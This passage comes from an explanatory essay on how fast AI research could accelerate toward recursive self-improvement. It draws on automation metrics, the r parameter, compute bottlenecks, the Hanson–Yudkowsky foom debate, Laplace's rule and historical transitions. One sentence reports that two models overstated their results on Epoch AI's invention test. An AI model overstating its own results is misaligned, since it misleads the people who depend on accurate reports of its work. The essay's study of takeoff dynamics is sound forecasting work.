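So an acceleration was under way for months before outsiders had good evidence of it. The delay was partly due to secrecy, as with the atomic bomb, and partly due to the time it takes to measure a change of slope. After a full year, the confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could have told from the index whether the pace had changed in the past week.

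### How much AI research AI can do alone

According to figures OpenAI has published, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human time by mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people. These figures measure effort rather than results, since an agent can spend a day on something useless.

The company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November, is more informative because it measures whether the agents succeeded. Of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

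The share of completed tasks doubled in seven months, rising by about a tenth of a percentage point a day, which no researcher could have noticed from one day to the next. The share can't double much more than once, and the remaining tasks are probably harder. Even at 100%, people would still be choosing the tasks and combining the results.

In October, Epoch AI tested something closer to invention by asking AI models to devise a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they weren't really inventing the method because they already knew about it.

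The test used only one method, which is a small sample. Human researchers also fail at most of what they try, and the published method is the one that worked, so the models were compared with a success rather than a typical attempt. The result is still consistent with METR's account, in which AI speeds up research mostly by doing what people ask of it.

### When the loop speeds up by itself

If AI eventually does all the research, whether progress keeps speeding up will depend on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists who study this use a number, *r*, for how many times software quality doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. "Quality" here means how much useful work AI does on the same computer chips. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down, even with no people involved, if *r* is below 1.

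The reason is that when quality doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, but the next doubling of quality also requires more research than the last. With an *r* of 1.5, it requires 1.59 times as much (2 to the power of 1/1.5). Because research is now twice as fast, that doubling takes 79% as long as the last one. With an *r* of 0.75, it requires 2.52 times as much research and takes 26% longer.

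If the first doubling takes six months and the number of chips stays the same, the later ones take:

| Doubling of quality | *r* = 0.75 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Seventh | 2 years | 6 months | 6½ weeks |
| Tenth | 4 years | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| All ten together | 17½ years | 5 years | 2 years and 2 months |

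Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. In the last column, they take a little over two years, and each doubling still takes weeks at that point. Doublings take less than a day only after the 23rd, when the software is about eight million times as good as at the start. In theory, all the doublings after the fifteenth would fit into the last month before quality became infinite, about two years and five months after the start.

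It is doubtful that any of that last month could happen. There must be some limit to how much work a chip can do, and software could reach that limit long before becoming a million times better. The calculation also assumes that each improvement takes effect at once. If each one requires a three-week training run, each cycle of the loop takes at least three weeks, however large the improvement.

Nobody knows the value of *r*. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 forecast, with a middle value of 1.2. At 1.2, the time per doubling halves only once every six doublings. The range is wide because researchers have to estimate *r* from past progress, when the number of researchers, computing power and software quality were all growing together.

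METR's estimate doesn't settle it either. A company can double its pace with an *r* below 1 if AI suddenly adds a lot of research effort, but the gain will then fade as ideas become harder to find. One year of faster progress looks much the same whether *r* is above or below 1. METR found no strong sign of diminishing returns, which favours a higher *r*, but most of its evidence on this is among the material Anthropic removed.

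### Chips and experiments

Research also needs computing power for experiments, and thinking faster doesn't give an AI more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thought can replace experiments, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used the same CES formula as Hanson, but with researchers and computing power in place of old and new growth modes.

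In that formula, the power *a* determines how well one input can substitute for the other. Suppose a laboratory starts with equal amounts of research labour and chips, then gets 1,000 times as much labour but no more chips. If *a* is 0.5, its output rises about 266-fold. If *a* is −1, its output only doubles, because the laboratory has to wait for chips to test nearly every idea.

In the simpler of two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model, labour could largely replace computing power. In the other, which accounted for the need to scale up experiments along with the largest models, it could not. Which version applies depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to what will work in a large model. If they are, AI researchers could run thousands of small tests on existing chips. If not, the number of large tests limits the pace of progress, however clever the researchers are.

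METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiments, computing power, data or ideas would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A bottleneck can also go unnoticed until other work speeds up. For example, a queue of a few days for chips hardly mattered when people needed a week to design an experiment.

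### The dispute over what comes next

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for AI progress in November 2026. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

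AI's progress in mathematics shows how far off expert forecasts can be, but it is a weaker precedent for AI research because mathematicians can check an idea without training a large model. Epoch AI's test suggests that AI was much weaker at inventing training methods than at mathematics in the same year.

Zvi Mowshowitz also expects a fast change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), he argues that METR's findings put events several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that a naive extrapolation leads to fully automated AI research in less than a year. He also quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's data on automation and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

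Forecasts like these are about when AI takes over the research, not whether *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, full automation brings a burst of progress that gradually slows down. Still, people who expected little acceleration have been wrong so far. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

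The best-known argument on the other side comes from the writer Ramez Naam, who argued in 2014 that a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard to design. Each round of self-improvement would then take longer than the one before, which is equivalent to *r* being below 1. Naam's example was Intel, which used thousands of engineers and its own latest computers to design better chips. This feedback loop produced steady growth but no explosion.

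Intel is a fair example of a loop that includes people. Its engineers did not double in number whenever its chips improved, but an AI company's agents can double when chips improve. Naam's point about difficulty is stronger, because it applies even when machines do all the work. Yudkowsky tried to answer it with an argument from brain evolution, but measurements of software progress are better evidence, and so far they fall on both sides of the line.

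The dispute may matter less to AI companies' critics and regulators than to forecasters. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues separate the loop inside AI research from the effects of companies using the resulting systems throughout the economy. Even a loop that later died down could produce systems that change a great deal of other work. If the pace of progress rose tenfold, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law would see 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace in that time, even if it rose no further.

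### What a doubled pace means in days

At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. That is very fast for an industry but still far from a takeoff of days. Suppose that going from human ability to far beyond it would have taken five years at the pace before October 2025. To do it in a month, AI would have to improve 60 times as fast, so the pace would have to double almost five more times. To fit a year's progress at the old pace into one day, it would have to double seven and a half more times.

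How soon that could happen depends on how the pace changes from here. It doubled in about a year, though the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. If it keeps doubling once a year, it will reach 60 times the old pace in late 2031. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, it will get there before the end of 2027. If ideas become harder to find, it may never get there. The single doubling measured is consistent with all three possibilities.

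People inside the companies experience progress as a series of steps rather than a smooth curve. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training a month or two apart, and each was a step up from the last. Employees who switch to a new model may well find that it can do something the model they used the day before could not. The switch takes a day, but the new model took several weeks to train, following months of work by people and earlier models.

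## What a handful of past transitions can support

One doubling in the pace of AI research can't show how the next will go, so forecasters also look to the few older and much larger changes. Nobody has shown that any of these took only days. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a series of blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how much that proves. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky would give it more than 10%.

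### Tested ideas or new causes

Hanson relied on what psychologists call the outside view, which means forecasting a project from how similar projects turned out rather than by thinking through its details. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a post from June 2008, he treated animal brains, humans, farming and industry as four similar cases and concluded that the next transition would take "a few years at most". He also warned that people who know the outside view works better still find reasons why their own case is an exception, as many did during the dot-com boom.

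Hanson did not think AI would resemble farming in every way. Any comparison keeps some features and ignores others, a simplification he called an abstraction. A hammer's length and weight help us work out how hard it hits, but we need to know that it conducts electricity to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. Since anyone can invent a new abstraction, he wanted people to test it on familiar cases before applying it to distant ones. His own came from the study of economic growth, where researchers had used them for decades. In *Vet Abstractions*, he later wrote that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk was their use of untested abstractions.

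One of Hanson's familiar cases was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The project looked like an ideal feedback loop, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community as well as a few big insights. Yudkowsky was astonished by the comparison, because a mouse doesn't change its user's brain.

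Yudkowsky thought the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anyone has flown one, because they understand each part precisely. For an ordinary software project, the record of similar projects is the best guide. But he thought that when the causes behind a pattern change, the record becomes unreliable and we can only draw rough conclusions from the causes themselves. His example in *The Weak Inside View* was Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. All the data on that trend come from human engineers, with "human neurons running at the same speed". If engineers thought a million times faster, chips should improve faster, though Yudkowsky didn't claim to know by how much.

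But anyone can claim that the causes have changed. Yudkowsky raised this problem himself in *The Outside View's Domain*, an imagined conversation. One character argues that after watching many people sleep, you can predict the length of another person's sleep more accurately than a cat's. The other asks what will stop every software manager from claiming that their project is as different from other projects as a cat is from a person. The reply is that such managers are fools and nothing can be done about it, which doesn't help anyone decide whether AI differs that much from past transitions. A more useful test is whether somebody can name the cause that has changed and show that the old pattern depended on it. Moore's law passes this test easily. Hanson's four transitions are harder to judge, because historians still disagree about what caused them.

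Hanson's method has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky pointed out that the history of computer chips fits several explanations equally well. Progress might depend on time, on investment, or on how much thinking researchers do. These explanations make different predictions about what happens once AI does the research, and we can't use past chip data to choose between them. Yudkowsky also asked which tested ideas would have let somebody predict human intelligence before it existed. Hanson conceded that some possible observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well.

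### A debate before there were people

Yudkowsky had explored this problem ten days earlier in *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a dialogue in which two observers who have never seen intelligence argue about early humans. The Believer thinks that brains with language will design complex machines within centuries, although natural selection needs hundreds of thousands of years for a complex adaptation. The Skeptic demands a precedent, since animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and argues that there must be diminishing returns. The Skeptic also argues that chimpanzees should do 95% as well as these humans because they share 95% of their genes, and doubts that brains could make anything without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins.

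When pressed, the Believer gives a 10% chance that a brain the size of a planet could produce a complex new design in a day, and the Skeptic chokes. The joke is that even the Believer is too cautious, with a boldest forecast that a billion years from now, brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in ten years.

The Skeptic dismisses any pace of change that has never occurred before. That rule would have excluded human technology and, earlier, life. So the lack of a precedent isn't enough to dismiss a fast takeoff.

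The dialogue doesn't show that a fast takeoff is likely, though. Yudkowsky chose the example knowing how it turned out, and many predictions of unprecedented change have come to nothing. When a commenter called it a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He wrote the dialogue to stop readers from rejecting an idea merely because it sounds absurd.

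The real history also favours the Skeptic on timing. People did find other ways to make things, as the Believer predicted, but humans had modern-sized brains for most of 300,000 years before anyone built a machine with a thousand parts. Human designers eventually became thousands of times faster than natural selection, but this took more than a hundred thousand years.

### Would other AIs keep up?

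Hanson objected to the dialogue by arguing that chimpanzees fell behind because species can't easily exchange genes, so a useful change in human brains could spread only as humans spread. Ideas, by contrast, pass between people by imitation and trade. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, because its neighbours copied it. Hanson asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching other AIs in the same way.

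Yudkowsky answered that the improvements would be changes to the AI's own mind, which a person couldn't install in a human brain. He also noted that AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that they rarely shared what they had learned. The second point is much weaker now, since most leading language models have the same basic design and developers often train new models on text generated by older ones.

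The objection is mostly about who would benefit. If discoveries spread quickly, one AI is less likely to leave all the others behind, but the whole group could still improve very fast. The objection is relevant to how long a takeoff lasts only if progress needs many small contributions from a large community, as Hanson thinks. AI Impacts reports his later view that intelligence depends on having many tools, none of them fully general. But a company that can run a million copies of an AI already has something like a large community.

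### Putting a number on "never before"

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* opportunities, the chance that it happens at the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). The transitions to culture, farming and industry all took longer than days, so the rule gives a 1/5, or 20%, chance that the next transition will take only days.

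The rule starts by treating every possible frequency of quick transitions, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. The chance that *n* transitions in a row are all slow is then 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1/4 for three transitions and 1/5 for four. Once we have seen three slow ones, the chance that the fourth is also slow is 1/5 divided by 1/4, or 80%. The other 20% is the chance that a fourth transition, if there is one, takes days. The chance that there will be one has to be estimated separately.

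The answer depends on what we count:

| Cases counted | Number | Chance that the next takes days |
|---|---|---|
| The human mind | 1 | 33% |
| Culture, farming and industry | 3 | 20% |
| Hanson's four transitions | 4 | 17% |
| Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, without the three that nobody can date | 5 | 14% |
| Their whole list | 8 | 10% |
| Their whole list, plus farming and industry | 10 | 8% |

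Yudkowsky thought the only comparable events were the origin of life and the origin of the human mind. Nobody knows how long the origin of life took, so that leaves only the human mind, the single case in the top row, and the 10% figure depends on more than biologists know. The result would change further if we added the snowflake yeast to culture, farming and industry and counted it as a transition that took days. The rule would then give (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33%.

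A critic and Hanson both took an outside view of the intelligence explosion but reached opposite conclusions. The critic grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true, while Hanson grouped it with growth transitions, which had happened four times. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010).

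A worse problem is that the rule also gives a 20% chance that the next transition will take less than a second, since none of the three human transitions did. The rule uses only the count and no other knowledge of the world. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains that the rule follows from assuming near-total ignorance and does not justify that assumption. We predict tomorrow's sunrise from our knowledge of how the Sun works, not by counting earlier sunrises. Statisticians also disagree about how to represent ignorance. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 12.5% for three cases and 5.6% for eight.

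Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success (here, a quick transition) and one imaginary failure (a slow one) to the record. According to Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, the imaginary success makes the estimate too high when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* likewise finds that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.

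Open Philanthropy found severe problems when it applied Laplace's rule to the arrival of human-level AI, and it prefers rules that let the forecaster choose the probability for the first case. In a simple version, a forecaster who starts at *p* reaches 1/(1/*p* + *n*) after *n* slow cases. After three cases, a forecaster who started at 50% reaches Laplace's 20%, one who started at 10% reaches 7.7%, and one who started at 1% reaches 0.97%. Three slow transitions should therefore change the mind of someone who began with no opinion, but hardly affect someone who already thought a takeoff lasting only days was very unlikely.

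### Slow clocks

All these calculations treat each past transition as a fair test of whether a transition can take days. But evidence counts against a theory only if the theory makes that evidence unlikely. If Yudkowsky is right that the pace of a transition depends on how fast the process driving it can try something, see the result and try again, farming would still have been slow, because farmers get one harvest a year. Human evolution would have been slow too, because a generation takes 25 years. People who think great changes always take a long time would expect the same history, so these cases are almost no help in choosing between the two theories.

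Laboratory evolution is a slightly better test because microbes reproduce quickly. Snowflake clusters took over the yeast in 60 days, or about 300 generations at about five generations a day. The same number of human generations would take 7,500 years. This favours the theory that the driver's own speed matters, although the experimenters had picked a change that needed only one mutation.

The table tentatively converts past transitions into AI time by counting cycles. It covers an AI that completes a cycle in an hour, which is about right for a small experiment, and one that needs a three-week training run for each cycle.

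| Change | One cycle | Number of cycles | At an hour each | At three weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters take over in yeast | a generation | 300 | 12 days | 17 years |
| Wheat and barley stop shattering | a harvest | 3,000 | 4 months | 170 years |
| Britain industrialises, 1760–1840 | a 30-year career | about 3 | 3 hours | 2 months |

The results range from three hours to 170 years, so cycle counts can't predict how long a takeoff would last. But they do show that we learn little from the fact alone that earlier transitions took centuries.

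Yudkowsky made a similar point with computer operations. A processor running at two billion steps a second performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he saw no reason to expect a process running on computers to match human ideas of what counts as a short time. But a single experiment takes many processor steps, and training a large model takes an enormous number. Yudkowsky also said that his argument would hold just as well if a takeoff lasted two years.

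### Absolute and relative speed

Farming took thousands of years to develop, but the hunting economy before it had hardly grown in that time. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in 2008, Hanson observed that each transition was much shorter than the time the earlier economy had needed to double. He gave the lengths as a few millennia and a few centuries. Taking three of each:

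| | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the transition | 3,000 years | 300 years |
| Doubling time before it | 250,000 years | 900 years |
| Length as a share of that doubling time | 1.2% | 33% |
| The same share of today's 19-year doubling time | 12 weeks | 6 years |

Even a ten-year takeoff would be far faster than either precedent in absolute terms, though slower than both in relative terms. A month-long takeoff would last about 0.4% of 19 years, roughly a third of farming's share. A one-day takeoff would be extreme even in relative terms, with a share about one-eightieth of farming's.

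One reason to prefer the relative measure is that doubling time partly reflects how quickly people can build things and copy one another, and the same abilities affect how quickly a new way of life spreads. But the measure depends on poor data. If a million of our ancestors had been alive two million years ago, instead of Hanson's ten thousand, their numbers would have doubled only twice before farming, once every million years. Farming's share would fall to 0.3%, and the equivalent today would be three weeks instead of twelve. For industry, using the traditional dates of 1760 to 1840 cuts the equivalent from six years to 20 months.

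The result also depends on which doubling time we use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, doubling every five and a half months. Farming's share of that doubling time is two days, and industry's is eight weeks. This is a looser comparison, because computing power is an input to one industry, while the historical figures describe whole populations or economies. But someone could use it to find a precedent for a takeoff of days in the same history that others cite against one.

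### What keeps its own pace

Faster thinking doesn't speed up everything. If people had thought a million times faster, 80 years of thinking about steam engines and spinning machines would have taken 42 minutes. But if just 1% of those 80 years had been spent waiting for furnaces to heat, ships to arrive and mortar to dry, the waiting would still have taken almost ten months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. Institutional procedures also take time. In 2020, US regulators held the key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice. The delay affected a single emergency decision about a vaccine that already existed.

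These delays are a strong reason to doubt that AI could transform the whole economy in a month, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI itself could improve that fast. A company that rewrites its own software doesn't have to build a factory or wait for a drug trial, though it still has to wait for chips and training runs. In the dialogue, the Skeptic's question about ribosomes was fair, and the Believer could answer only that brains would think of a way. Anyone who expects a takeoff of days has to explain how AI would get around each delay and how long it would take to find a way.

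### A century in a decade

History can also help people imagine a given pace of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to picture everything people discovered, built and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first people would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929. The six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test would have shrunk to eight months. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

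In practice, technology would speed up but people would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest another version, in which the century still takes a hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Officials would face the same inventions and crises with a tenth of the time to think about them.

The exercise assumes a tenfold speed-up, so it isn't evidence that such a decade will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a speed-up of that size is likely for a separate reason. They estimate that once AI does as much research as people do, its research effort could keep growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% a year for human researchers. That forecast depends on whether recent trends in chips and software continue, and on how much of the extra effort turns into discoveries.

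A century of change in a decade would still be much slower than a takeoff that took days. To fit a century of change into a month, events would have to move 1,200 times as fast as they did, and the missile crisis would last about 15 minutes.
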